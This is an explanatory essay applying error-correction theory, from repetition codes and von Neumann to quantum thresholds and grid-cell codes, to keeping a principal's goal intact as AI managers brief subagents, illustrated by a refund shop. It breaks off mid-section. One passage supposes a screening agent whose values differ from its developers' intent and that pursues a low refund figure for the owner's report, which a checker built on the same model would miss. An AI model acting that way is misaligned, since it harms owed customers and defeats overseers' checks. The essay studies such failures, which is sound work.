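# Error correction for goals and values in chains of AI delegation

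## What error correction requires, and what it would mean for a goal

Error correction means storing or sending information with deliberate redundancy, so that a machine can detect and fix a fault before more accumulate. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain et al., 2026) lists Wi-Fi, hard drives, QR codes and the Voyager 2 space probe among the technologies that rely on it. Single bits in these systems do go wrong, but the systems still work because they correct errors faster than new ones occur.

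People now give work to AI systems that delegate parts of it to other AI systems, which raises the question of whether error correction could also protect a goal as it is passed along. In such a delegation chain, a principal (the person or body whose goal the chain should serve) instructs an AI manager. The manager writes instructions, called briefs, for subagents, which may write briefs for subagents of their own. Each agent restates the goal in its own words and may change it in the process.

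Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an AI manager to cut refund losses without refusing anyone who is owed money. The manager assigns one subagent to screen claims and another to answer customers. A customer posts back a faulty kettle, but the courier loses the parcel, so the warehouse has no record of a return. The owner would pay the refund if they knew this. Whether the agents pay it depends on whether the instructions still say not to refuse anyone who is owed money after being rewritten twice.

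### Three copies of one bit

Coding theory starts with a single bit, 0 or 1, sent over a channel that sometimes flips it. The three-bit repetition code sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. These two strings, called codewords, are the only valid ones. A receiver who gets 011 knows there was an error, because 011 is not a codeword, and decodes it as 1, the majority value.

The number of flips a code can detect or correct depends on its distance, the smallest number of places in which any two codewords differ. A code with distance *d* can detect up to *d* − 1 flips and correct up to (*d* − 1)/2, rounded down. The repetition code here has distance three, so it detects two flips and corrects one. A string with one flip is still closer to the codeword it came from, but a string with two is closer to the other codeword.

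In majority voting, the receiver looks at all three bits. It can make the same repair by checking only whether bit 1 matches bit 2 and whether bit 1 matches bit 3.

| Received string | Bits 1 and 2 | Bits 1 and 3 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 | match | match | none |
| 100 or 011 | differ | differ | flip bit 1 |
| 010 or 101 | differ | match | flip bit 2 |
| 001 or 110 | match | differ | flip bit 3 |

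Engineers call these questions parity checks and the pair of answers the syndrome. Each row of the table contains two opposite strings, which give the same syndrome. Someone who sees only the syndrome learns where the fault is, but not whether the message was 0 or 1.

The repair relies on a guess about which bits flipped, though, and the guess can be wrong. *Homological Quantum Error Correction with Torsion* (2024) sets out that a flip of bit 3 gives the same syndrome as flips of bits 1 and 2 together. If 000 has become 110, the receiver changes it to 111, which makes all three bits wrong. If all three bits flip before the check, one codeword becomes the other and both checks pass.

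The result therefore depends on how often two or all three bits flip. IBM Quantum's *Repetition codes* calculates this for a channel that flips each bit independently with probability *p*. Exactly two bits flip with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three with probability *p*³, so the chance of a wrong result is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A fault rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, while a rate of 10% falls only to 2.8%, a much smaller improvement for the same threefold redundancy. If the fault rate is above one half, the code makes errors more likely.

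### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

That calculation assumes the receiver takes the majority vote without error. John von Neumann dropped this assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, his 1952 lectures, published in 1956. In his model, every part of the machine, including the parts that take the vote, fails with some probability ε.

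Without error correction, such a machine gradually loses the information it stores. Von Neumann considered a memory element that has to keep repeating a pulse, and showed that its advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each cycle, where ε is the chance of an error in that cycle. If ε is 0.5%, the element is right 68% of the time after 100 cycles and barely more than 50% after 500. The lectures call this end state "irrelevance", meaning that the output no longer has anything to do with the input. Gacs and Reif (1988) concluded more generally that any information a computation stores, even briefly, decays unless something actively maintains it.

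The first remedy in the lectures is to build the machine three times, feed all three copies the same input, and pass the results through a component that outputs the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The last bracket is the repetition code again. The ε in front comes from the voter's own failures, and adding copies doesn't remove it. If the machine votes at every stage of a long computation, the error settles a little above ε, provided that ε is below 1/6 and the copies start out better than chance. Voters that fail 8% of the time keep the machine's error at about 10%. If ε is above 1/6, the output degrades until it is no better than a coin toss.

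That limit is an ideal one. The construction that von Neumann could prove to work required parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time. The number of parts also roughly triples with each step of depth, so a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

Triplication also requires three lines that are meant to carry the same thing. If they carry different things, the bound on the error after one step is ε + 3η, and it grows with every operation. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) identifies this as the difference between noisy circuits and teams of AI agents. The inputs to a voting gate are redundant copies, whereas a manager's subagents usually do different jobs, so having more of them adds no redundancy. For example, an agent that screens refund claims and one that answers customers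 have nothing to vote on. A builder who wants a vote has to pay for several agents to do the same job.

A second design in von Neumann's lectures carries each message on a bundle of thousands of lines. The bundle counts as a "yes" when at least 93% of its lines fire and as a "no" when at most 7% do; anything in between is a malfunction. Ordinary operations can increase the share of wrong lines. With bundles of five lines, for example, two inputs that each have one bad line can produce an output with two. The design therefore alternates working parts with restoring organs, which group the lines in threes and replace each group with its majority value. This reduces the share of wrong lines in a bundle from 10% to about 2.8%, by the same formula as before. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes could run eight hours between errors if each line were replaced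 by a bundle of 14,000.

Restoring organs have two requirements that carry over to goals fairly directly. The first is that the machine must shuffle the lines between stages, because three lines that split from a single source share its errors. Otherwise, in von Neumann's words, the machine "remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". The second is that the organ must have at least two resting states. If it pulls every bundle to the same level, the output no longer depends on the input, and the information is lost. An AI editor that turned every brief into the same cautious refund policy would fail in this way. Its output would be consistent but would carry nothing of what this particular owner wanted.

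### The threshold

Quantum computers face a more severe version of the problem. Their basic units, qubits, fail about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 operations on present hardware, Spencer and colleagues report, while large useful computations may need failure rates of one in a billion or less. The threshold theorems of the 1990s provided the theoretical answer. *Approaches to Quantum Error Correction* traces their central idea to von Neumann's work.

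Engineers lay out the circuit so that a single fault anywhere can spoil at most one qubit in a block. A code of distance 3 can repair that qubit, so failure takes two faults in the same block before the next repair. If *c* pairs of places can produce such a failure, and each place fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of failure is at most about *cp*². The protected qubit then behaves like a better component. *Resilient Quantum Computation* describes concatenation, which applies the same code again with these protected qubits as the components. The error rate goes from *p* to *cp*², then to *c*(*cp*²)², and so on.

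This helps only if *cp*² is smaller than *p*, which means *p* must be below a threshold of 1/*c*. If *c* is 100, the threshold is 1%. Parts that fail 0.1% of the time then give a failure rate of 0.01% after one level of coding, one in a million after two, and one in ten billion after three. With the same design and overhead, parts that fail 2% of the time give a failure rate of 4% after one level and 16% after two.

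Gottesman's *Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerance* gives the error rate after *L* levels of coding as *p*ₜ(*p*/*p*ₜ)^(2^*L*), where *p*ₜ is the threshold. Above the threshold, the extra parts add errors faster than the code removes them, and a machine without any code does better. The threshold value depends heavily on the circuit and on what one can prove. The rigorous results that Gottesman surveyed put it at one error in 50,000 operations or higher, while simulations suggested that it might reach 5%, with perhaps a million times as many qubits and gates. For the surface code, a leading current design, Spencer and colleagues give a threshold of 0.1% to 1% and a requirement of 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits for each protected one. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* expresses the gain from a single level as running time. A machine without a code runs for about 1/*p* steps before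 an error, and a coded one runs for about 1/(*cp*²), where *c* = 1/*p*ₜ.

### Checks that leave the data alone

A quantum computer cannot read its qubits and take a majority vote. A qubit can hold a combination of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, and reading it destroys the combination. Nor can the computer copy the qubit first, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. The repetition code for qubits instead spreads the state over three of them as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. A circuit with some extra qubits then measures only whether pairs of qubits match. Both parts of the combination give the same result, so the measurement leaves them unchanged. Gottesman writes that the syndrome, the result of these measurements, "does not tell us anything about the encoded state".

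The laws of physics require that separation in quantum error correction. In a delegation chain, it is desirable because no agent has a copy of the true objective, so any check on a brief has to work without one. The true objective is everything the principal wants, including what the principal never wrote down.

The three-qubit code also shows that passing checks are evidence only about the faults a code was designed to detect. Qubits can also suffer a phase flip, which turns the plus sign in α|000⟩ + β|111⟩ into a minus. The result is a valid encoded state for a different message, so both checks pass. The code also makes phase flips more likely, because they can occur on any of three qubits instead of one. By IBM Quantum's formula, a phase-flip rate of 1% per qubit becomes a rate of about 2.9% for the encoded message. Peter Shor's nine-qubit code of 1995 solved the problem by nesting the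 three-qubit code with a second code designed for phase flips.

### Four ways to refuse the kettle

Back at the shop, the customer whose parcel went missing receives a refusal. At least four different errors could have produced it.

The owner may have misstated the goal. The owner was thinking of a recent run of fraud when adding that the shop pays only for goods that have come back, and forgot that couriers lose parcels. The manager and the subagents then do exactly what the owner asked. In coding terms, the sender meant 0 but sent 111, and comparing the three copies can't reveal the mistake.

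Perhaps the request was fine and a subagent misread its brief. The manager told the screening agent to require proof of return and would have accepted a post office receipt, but the agent took "proof" to mean a warehouse scan. Of the four errors, this one looks most like a flipped bit, because the agent turned a correct message into a wrong one, and a second reader of the same brief might well have understood it correctly.

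An agent can also understand the goal and lose it while working. At first, the screening agent pays a refund if the claim includes a postal receipt. Four hundred claims later, with the running total of refunds always in view, it also requires a scan, though nobody has changed the brief. Goal drift, the movement of an agent's behaviour away from the goal it received, is more like the forgetful memory element than a noisy channel. A check at handover comes too early to catch it. It also matters which agent drifts. In He's account, an error in a subagent's context (the text it is working from) disappears when the subagent finishes, while an error in the top agent's context stays for the whole task.

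Finally, the agent's own values may differ from those its developers intended. It may understand the brief and still have access to it, but work towards something else, such as a low refund figure in the owner's weekly report. Error-correcting codes can handle malicious faults if there are only a few. A distance-3 code, for example, repairs any single flip, even one chosen by an adversary. But subagents that run on the same model as the agent probably share its values, as does a checker that runs on that model. If so, the checker would miss the error, just as both checks miss it when three bits flip.

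The customer gets the same email every time, but the remedies have little in common: the owner rewrites the request, the manager clarifies the brief, the screening agent rereads the brief periodically, or someone replaces the model.

### What a goal would have to satisfy

The mathematics above assumes four conditions: the valid states are known in advance and separated from one another, faults are rare and mostly independent, checks can work without the protected data, and checking and repair are reliable enough.

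A goal seems to differ from a bit most in lacking a known set of valid states. The repetition code has two codewords, and the receiver knows both before the message arrives. Nobody has a list of the valid meanings of "cut refund losses without refusing anyone who is owed money". We can list at least some of its readings, which are interpretations specific enough to settle what to do in a given case. "Proof means a warehouse scan" and "proof means any evidence of posting" are two readings that give different answers on the kettle claim. Other readings differ only by degree, as when one agent allows 30 days for a return and another allows 31. Continuous quantities like these have no gap between valid values where an error would show up as invalid.

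Independence of errors is the condition that quantum theorists insist on most. The analysis in *Threshold Accuracy for Quantum Computation* assumes that errors are effectively independent, and Gottesman calls this the only necessary assumption of the several behind the threshold, though short-range correlations do little harm. Designers of agent systems tend to assume independence. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a scheme in which several model calls vote on each small step of a task, treats the errors of separate calls as statistically independent because the calls use different random seeds and sampling temperatures. That may be close to true for small, well-specified steps. It is unlikely to hold for an ambiguous word in a brief, such as "proof", because changing the seed does not change how the model understands the word.

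Suppose that each of three agents errs at random on 1% of claims, and that on another 1% all three share a misreading. Voting reduces the random part to 0.03% but leaves the shared part at 1%, and it would do the same with thirty agents who shared the misreading. An error that several agents make together, called a common-mode error, therefore sets a floor on the error rate. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), an attempt at a general algebra of unreliable problem-solvers, proves that this floor stays above zero whenever a shared cause can make the voters less accurate than chance.

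Errors also need to be rare, because the chance of failure compounds along a chain. If a result needs ten dependent steps and each is right 95% of the time, Aksu's rule for independent errors gives a 60% chance that the whole chain is right. By He's estimate, one brief in sixteen goes off-target. That would be a very high fault rate for a transistor, but nobody has measured the threshold that determines whether it is too high for a chain of agents.

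The manager can detect some faults without knowing the right answer. If two screening agents are given the kettle claim and one pays while the other refuses, their disagreement reveals a fault. Agreement is harder to interpret. A parity check gives the same result for 000 and 111, which suits an engineer because the code only has to preserve whichever message the sender chose. Two agents that both refuse the customer also pass the check. But the owner cares which codeword the chain has settled on, and a comparison inside the chain can't distinguish one from the other.

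Aksu gives a rule for how much a check improves reliability. If a checker accepts good work with probability β and bad work with probability α, its acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is right by β/α, so long as the checker's mistakes are independent of the worker's. Suppose a screening agent decides 80% of claims correctly, so the odds that a decision is right are 4 to 1. A checker that passes 90% of correct decisions and 30% of wrong ones raises the odds for those it accepts to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. A checker that passes good and bad work equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however many times the manager runs it. Repair has to meet a similar standard, since an agent that rewrites a faulty brief can misread it too. Von Neumann remarked that the output of a single-line machine can be no more reliable than its last component. The same limit applies to the shop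 when a single agent makes the final decision, because the output can be no more reliable than the agent that sends the email.

For qubits, engineers can quantify these conditions and compare them with a threshold. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) starts from the lack of such numbers for agents. Designers of low-density parity-check codes, which combine many small parity checks, can predict precisely when a large code will start to work. According to the paper, people who build agent networks instead adjust the number of agents and the placement of checkers by trial and error until a benchmark score goes up.

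## Reduce the goal to a finite set of readings

A continuous value such as a return limit has no gaps between its valid values. A builder can create gaps by deciding in advance which values or readings are valid and making every agent choose one, which stops small errors from adding up.

### Rounding at each hand-off

Suppose the owner accepts returns for 30 days, about 4.3 weeks, and agents in a chain pass the limit on as a number of weeks. Each agent adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 weeks, or about 17 hours. These errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of hand-offs. After 100 hand-offs, the limit is typically off by 0.1 × √100 = 1 week.

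If each agent rounds the limit to the nearest whole week before passing it on, any error smaller than half a week disappears at the next hand-off. Half a week is five standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, one large enough to persist occurs about 6 times in ten million hand-offs, so the chance of at least one in 100 hand-offs is about 6 in 100,000.

Rounding introduces an error at the start. A limit of thirty days rounds to four weeks, or 28 days, so every agent refuses a customer who writes on day 29. Rounding to whole units can change a value by up to 0.5, and no later agent can recover the difference. The typical error is 0.29, and an unrounded value takes about eight hand-offs to drift that far. A chain with a manager and two layers of subagents has three hand-offs, over which the unrounded limit drifts by only 0.17, so rounding to whole weeks would probably do more harm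 than good there.

The benefit of rounding also depends heavily on the size of the errors. If the typical random error in each restatement is 0.2 weeks instead of 0.1, the chance of at least one slip in 100 hand-offs rises from 0.006% to 71%. Size also matters when the errors are all in the same direction. If every agent lengthens the limit by 0.1 weeks, an unrounded limit grows by ten weeks over 100 hand-offs, while a rounded one doesn't change. If every agent adds 0.6 weeks, rounding turns each addition into a whole week, and the limit grows by 100 weeks instead of 60.

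In practice an agent can just copy "30 days", because written digits are already a discrete code. Parts of a goal that agents put into their own words, such as how generous to be with a doubtful claim, are harder to pass on accurately.

### What a quantum code keeps continuous

Quantum codes can protect something that doesn't come from a finite list, although the repetition code and rounding both suggest that error correction requires one. In the encoded state α|000⟩ + β|111⟩, the numbers α and β can vary continuously, and the code preserves them whatever they are. *Error Correction for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2022) defines a quantum code as a subspace, which here means all the combinations of |000⟩ and |111⟩. Engineers have to know the subspace in advance, but not which state in it they are protecting.

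Quantum errors are continuous too, since a disturbance can alter a qubit by any amount. *Introduction to Quantum Error Correction with Stabilizer Codes* (2025) works through an error that mostly leaves a qubit alone but mixes in a small amount ε of a bit flip. The checks then show no error with probability (1 − ε)²/(1 − 2ε + 2ε²), and otherwise show a flip of that qubit. If ε is 0.1, the probabilities are 98.8% and 1.2%. When the checks show no error, the measurement itself has removed the error. When they show a flip, the measurement has turned the slight error into a complete flip, which the usual repair undoes.

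The textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) gives the general version for Shor's nine-qubit code. Any such disturbance of a single qubit is a weighted sum of four possibilities: no change, a bit flip, a phase flip, or both flips. Measuring the syndrome leaves only one of them, so a code that can correct those three errors can correct any weighted sum of them. The encoded state survives because an error on one qubit can push it out of the valid subspace but can't turn it into a different valid state.

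Rounding also has a quantum counterpart. *The Focked-up ZX Calculus* (2024) describes a code that places a continuous quantity, such as a particle's position, on a grid of points √π apart. The checks measure how far the position is from the nearest grid point without showing which grid point that is. A correction undoes any shift smaller than half the spacing. An equivalent check on the return limit would show that it was 0.1 weeks too long without showing whether it should be four weeks or five.

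A goal doesn't have to come from a finite list, as long as the builder knows what form a valid goal takes. The owner could set any time limit and price ceiling in a refund policy, and the agents could compare their copies. But they would have no equivalent of the measurement that removes small errors in quantum error correction. If every agent lengthens the time limit by a few hours, checking it neither removes the change nor makes it large enough to notice. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) calls the theory of error correction for classical analogue computation "not well developed", and a goal expressed in continuous quantities is closer to that case.

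### Codes for real numbers

Some kinds of error can be removed from real numbers without rounding. Suppose the manager sends the limit 4.3 three times, and one copy arrives as 9. The median of the three is exactly 4.3. The differences between the copies, 0 and 4.7, depend only on the error, so they act as a syndrome. But if the copies arrive as 4.2, 4.35 and 4.4, the median is 4.35 and the original value is lost.

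Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, extend this idea to long messages. The sender multiplies *n* real numbers, *f*, by a matrix *A* to produce a longer list of *m* numbers. Errors *e* of any size then change some of the entries, and the receiver gets *y* = *Af* + *e*. A second matrix *F*, chosen so that *FA* = 0, gives the syndrome:

*Fy* = *F*(*Af* + *e*) = *Fe*.

The syndrome depends only on the errors, not on the message. Many patterns of error fit the same syndrome, and the receiver wants the one that changes the fewest entries. Searching for it directly would take too long. Candes and Tao instead choose the message whose encoding has the smallest total absolute difference from *y*. If the message is one number sent three times, this method picks the median of the three received values. They prove that it recovers *f* exactly if the matrix is suitable and few enough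 entries are wrong.

No method can succeed once half the entries are wrong, because the received list could then be an equal mixture of two different messages. In experiments, the method recovered the message exactly with up to about 17% of entries wrong when *m* was twice *n*, and up to about 34% when *m* was four times *n*. For random matrices, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery only up to about 0.02% and 0.04%, respectively.

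The method needs most entries to be exactly right. Candès and Randall (2006), in *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, studied messages that have small errors, such as those from rounding, as well as large ones. Their decoders recovered the message about as accurately as if only the small errors had occurred. In a delegation chain, a code of this kind could remove the effect of one subagent that badly misread a number, but it would not correct a slight shift that all the agents made.

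### Codes modelled on grid cells

*Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the small errors, using networks in which every neuron's output is slightly off. Averaging *N* copies reduces noise of size σ only to σ/√*N*, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred copies. The paper's alternative comes from grid cells, neurons that help mammals keep track of where they are. Different groups of these cells repeat their activity at different distances as the animal moves.

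The code stores a number as its position within several repeating cycles. With cycles of length 3, 5 and 7, the number 11 becomes 2/3, 1/5 and 4/7 of a cycle, while 12 becomes 0, 2/5 and 5/7. Neighbouring numbers therefore have different positions on every cycle. If only the whole numbers from 0 to 14 are valid, any two of them differ on at least two of the three cycles. The decoder compares the noisy positions with those of every valid number and picks the best match. Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018) found in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* that with a realistic number of cell groups, even random cycle lengths come close to the best possible capacity, so the lengths do not need fine tuning.

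Zlokapa and colleagues prove that a network built this way can carry out computations of any length with arbitrarily little error if the noise is below a threshold. The grid code corrects small errors, and a repetition code around it handles connections that fail completely and output zero. With ten cycles and 3,000 repetitions, the estimated limits were noise of about 1.4 and a connection failure rate of about 70%. Real neurons are below both limits, with noise of about 0.5 and a failure rate of about 50%.

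The code can remove small errors because it stores one of a discrete set of values. It is a much more robust form of rounding, and like rounding, it cannot detect a value that is valid but wrong. *Size Matters* reports that grid cells in living rodents accumulate error as the animal crosses open ground, and that the boundaries of its surroundings reduce this error.

### Five test claims

"Refuse nobody who is owed money" isn't a number, so the builder has to construct the valid values. Suppose the shop is deciding what to do about returns that never reached the warehouse, and someone lists four readings of the owner's request:

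- **Scan:** pay only after the warehouse has scanned the goods.
- **Receipt:** pay anyone who has a posting receipt.
- **Courier:** pay when the courier confirms that it lost the parcel.
- **Thirty days:** pay on either a receipt or a courier's confirmation, but only if the claim arrives within 30 days.

The manager then asks a subagent whether it would pay each of five claims, none of which has a warehouse scan. An answer of 1 means "pay".

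| Claim | Scan | Receipt | Courier | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle: receipt, no word from courier, day 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toaster: receipt, no word from courier, day 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp: receipt, courier confirms loss, day 45 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blender: no receipt, courier confirms loss, day 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Iron: no receipt, courier confirms loss, day 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

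The columns, read downwards, are the codewords 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011. Any two differ in at least three places, so the code can correct one wrong answer. If the subagent answers 10100, its answers differ from the Receipt column in one place and from every other column in at least two. The manager can infer that the subagent has the Receipt reading and made a mistake about the toaster. If the owner wanted a different reading, the manager knows which misunderstanding to correct.

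The kettle and the blender alone would distinguish the four readings. The other three claims are redundancy, and five is the fewest claims that let every pair of four readings differ in at least three answers. Larger codes need proportionally less redundancy, since seven yes-or-no answers can separate 16 readings equally well. Some sets of answers reveal an error that the code can't correct. The four codewords and the strings one error away from them account for 24 of the 32 possible strings, and the remaining eight, such as 10010, differ from every reading in at least two answers.

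An engineer can choose codewords freely, but a builder has to find claims that produce them. This is hard when two readings rarely disagree. A 30-day limit and a 31-day limit differ only for claims made on day 31, so separating them by a distance of three would take three such claims.

Similar claims also tend to fail together. Suppose the kettle and toaster customers sent photographs of their receipts, the lamp customer sent the original, and a subagent with the Receipt reading accepts only originals. It answers 00100. The nearest codeword is 00000, so the manager wrongly concludes that the subagent requires a warehouse scan. The kettle and toaster claims were meant to be redundant, but a single misunderstanding changed both answers.

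### A reading that nobody listed

Suppose a subagent pays on a posting receipt only for goods under £50. All five test claims are for appliances under £50, so it answers 11100 and passes with no errors. But it will refuse the customer whose £200 coffee machine goes missing. If the shop's claims fall into 20 kinds, any set of answers for five of those kinds fits 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different pay-or-refuse rules.

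A worse failure occurs when the list omits the owner's reading. The owner asked the shop not to refuse anyone who is owed money, so perhaps a receipt or a courier's confirmation should be enough, however late the claim arrives. A subagent that understands this answers 11111. The code rounds that answer to the nearest codeword, 11011 (the Thirty days reading), and so changes the subagent's correct answer about the lamp into a refusal.

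Asking the owner for a longer list of readings is of limited help. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people can't declare in advance everything that might matter to them, and that "we often leave out what seems obvious when making a request". The missing readings are therefore likely to include the ones the owner takes for granted.

Formal theory has the same gap. *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026) defines codes for meanings, but these codes also start from a finite set of messages that someone must already have compiled. The paper offers several measures of error, including one based on what follows logically from a message. That measure suits goals better than comparing wording, because two differently worded briefs can require the same actions.

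### Options, tests, specifications and rules

AI developers already use several methods to make a request discrete. The simplest is a menu, as in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), where a model lists possible interpretations with an answer to each. One proposed use is to let the user choose among them. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) includes a method that tracks several candidate interpretations and asks the question whose answer would most help the decision. If four refund readings were equally likely, a question about the kettle would rule out two, and a question about the blender would determine which of the other two was meant.

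Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, used a menu to measure how often one model misunderstands a message from another. They sent 6,629 questions to five models. In a separate call, each model chose between the intended task, a similar but wrong task, and "None of these". For "Who designed this building?", for example, the intended task is to give a person's name, and the wrong one is to give a profession. The models chose wrongly between 1.7% and 10.7% of the time.

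In a further test with 1,579 questions, rewriting the messages reduced the error rate from 4.16% to 2.31%. Nearly all the changed messages kept the original question and added a line stating what kind of output it required. Telling the rewriting system which model would receive the message made almost no difference, because the same addition helped all five models. A manager can do the same with little effort by stating the required output in every brief, whichever model will read it.

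But menus are an imperfect measure of understanding. A model that picks "none of these" may have an unlisted task in mind or may simply be unsure. Yang and colleagues also note that seeing the options may change how a model reads the message. In about a third of the cases where a model chose the wrong option, the same model answered correctly when it did the task separately. Most of the worst model's excess errors came from whichever option was listed last. A subagent's choice from a menu of refund policies is therefore only partial evidence of how it will handle the kettle claim.

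Benchmarks can also make menus look more widely applicable than they are. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) represent each ambiguous request as a finite set of intents plus the variables that separate them. A model scores 1 for identifying the right intent and 0 otherwise, before deductions for cost and unhelpful questions. They kept a request only if its readings were cleanly distinguishable and none was overwhelmingly likely, and they dropped borderline cases. These and other filters left 4,836 of 7,220 requests from one source and 1,451 of 2,000 from another. Good scores would show that models can resolve requests that already divide into distinct readings, but many of the owner's uncertainties about refunds probably don't divide that way.

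Tests let users clarify a request by judging specific cases instead of descriptions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single 2 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another removes both and returns 1, 3, 4. An example of the correct output shows which one the user intends. TiCoder, a system the paper describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which their results differ, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. The user doesn't have to think of the readings or describe the difference between them.

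In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. This is the most encouraging evidence that a few well-chosen cases can convey what a person means, although the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also depends on the candidates disagreeing. If they all misread the goal in the same way, no input separates them, and the user gets no question that would reveal the mistake. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs.

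A formal specification covers every case by stating a property that all correct results must have. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs, since many may be equally good. Ideally, the set of programs that the specification accepts matches this set. A specification that accepts too few programs rejects good work, while one that accepts too many can let bad work pass with a proof of correctness.

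Lahiri gives an example of the second problem, a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", yet an empty result always satisfies it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The repaired specification requires an element to appear in the result if and only if it appears in both lists. The refund equivalent is "every customer we pay has valid evidence", which a subagent can satisfy by paying nobody. The owner also needs to require that every customer with valid evidence gets paid.

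Even the corrected sentence depends on what "valid evidence" means, and a proof can't settle that. Lahiri writes that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. Specifications have worked well where a detailed written standard already exists. One system Lahiri surveys turned the published standards for 20 network formats into verified programs for reading data in those formats. The shop has no comparable standard for deciding who is owed money.

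Firm rules deliberately leave more of the goal unstated. "Never refuse a customer who has a posting receipt" is easy to copy word for word, and a checker can apply it to each decision. But a subagent can obey it by leaving every difficult claim under review forever. The rule also only approximates the owner's view from the start, because the owner would want to refuse a customer with a forged receipt. Such rules suit errors that are serious and easy to recognise, and they need other instructions alongside them.

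It would make sense for the shop's owner to decide a few claims on which the candidate readings disagree, and for those decisions to go down the chain with the brief. A rule about receipts could protect against the worst refusals. Each subagent would also need a way to report that none of the listed readings fits an unfamiliar claim, so that it doesn't just apply the nearest one.

### Copying a message or reconstructing it

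The physicist David Deutsch argues that reliable error correction has to be digital. According to *Book Review*, a summary of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, a digital system "corrects to the norm", removing the peculiarities of the physical medium carrying the message. Without this correction, slight errors would add up. Deutsch counts human language as digital. Languages build their words from a finite set of sounds, so someone who hears a message in a thick accent can pass it on without reproducing the accent.

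The rounding calculation supports Deutsch's claim where small errors affect every hand-off. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because Candes and Tao's codes can remove large errors from continuous values as long as enough entries are untouched. Digital copying may also do little to preserve a goal's meaning, as language shows. Listeners correct what they hear to a finite set of sounds, but they have no finite set of meanings to correct to. The screening agent, for example, receives every letter of "proof" correctly but still misreads the word.

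Richard Dawkins made a related claim about culture. In TIME's *The Selfish Meme* (1999), he recalls that his father taught him to fold a Chinese junk out of paper when he was about nine. He taught his friends, and the skill spread through his school. His father had learned it during an almost identical craze at the same school 25 years earlier. In the introduction to Susan Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*, from which the essay was adapted, Dawkins called such instructions "self-normalising". A child who sees a slightly crooked fold understands that the paper should be folded in half, and folds it straight. A drawing of the junk would get steadily worse as children copied it from one another.

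The anthropologist Dan Sperber replied in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a chain of very similar items, each causing the next, doesn't prove that anyone copied anything. Hearing a laugh can set off another, for example, but the second laugh's sound comes mostly from that person's own biology. Likewise, the child who straightens the crooked fold uses knowledge that wasn't in the fold. Sperber argues that people reconstruct what a message probably meant, and that traditions stay stable because people reconstruct in similar ways. On this view, calling the instructions self-normalising restates the stability that needs explaining.

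*More Memetic Misunderstandings* calls this a straw man, and points out that genetics is sound even though genes don't transmit hairstyles. But Sperber's objection seems right about what keeps the paper junk stable, because an observer who didn't recognise that the paper was being folded in half would have no reason to straighten a crooked fold. *dreams of memes and replicator machines*, by a former meme enthusiast, also concludes that culture evolves with very few digital replicators.

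The difference matters for delegation when the principal wants something unusual. Language models also fill in unclear instructions from what they learned in training. If the owner wanted an ordinary refund policy, a subagent may well reconstruct it correctly from a garbled brief. But if the owner wants to pay every claim under £20 without evidence, a subagent might take this for a mistake and require proof as usual. The agents below it would have no reason to object, so the wrong policy would pass down the chain unchanged.

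A builder can test for this by sending two policies through the same chain, one ordinary and one unusual. If both arrive intact, the agents are preserving what they received. If only the ordinary one does, the agents may have relied more on what they already expected than on the brief.

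## Find out whether models' goals shift in steps or by degrees

Making the codewords for the refund policy took work because someone had to list possible readings and find claims that distinguished them. Less of this work would be needed if language models already had distinct states. Repeated rewriting might return a slightly altered brief to one of a few meanings, or a model's values might have only a few stable settings. Either would remove small errors without anyone looking for them.

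### Rewriting a sentence 50 times

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, asked four models to rephrase a sentence, then to rephrase the result, and so on for 50 steps. At each step, the model received only the instruction and the latest sentence. The 450 starting sentences came from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news reports.

The outcome depended mainly on the method for choosing each word. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the chains typically settled within a few steps into a single sentence or a short cycle of sentences. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", one model alternated between that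 sentence and "We start with a prologue". Another alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

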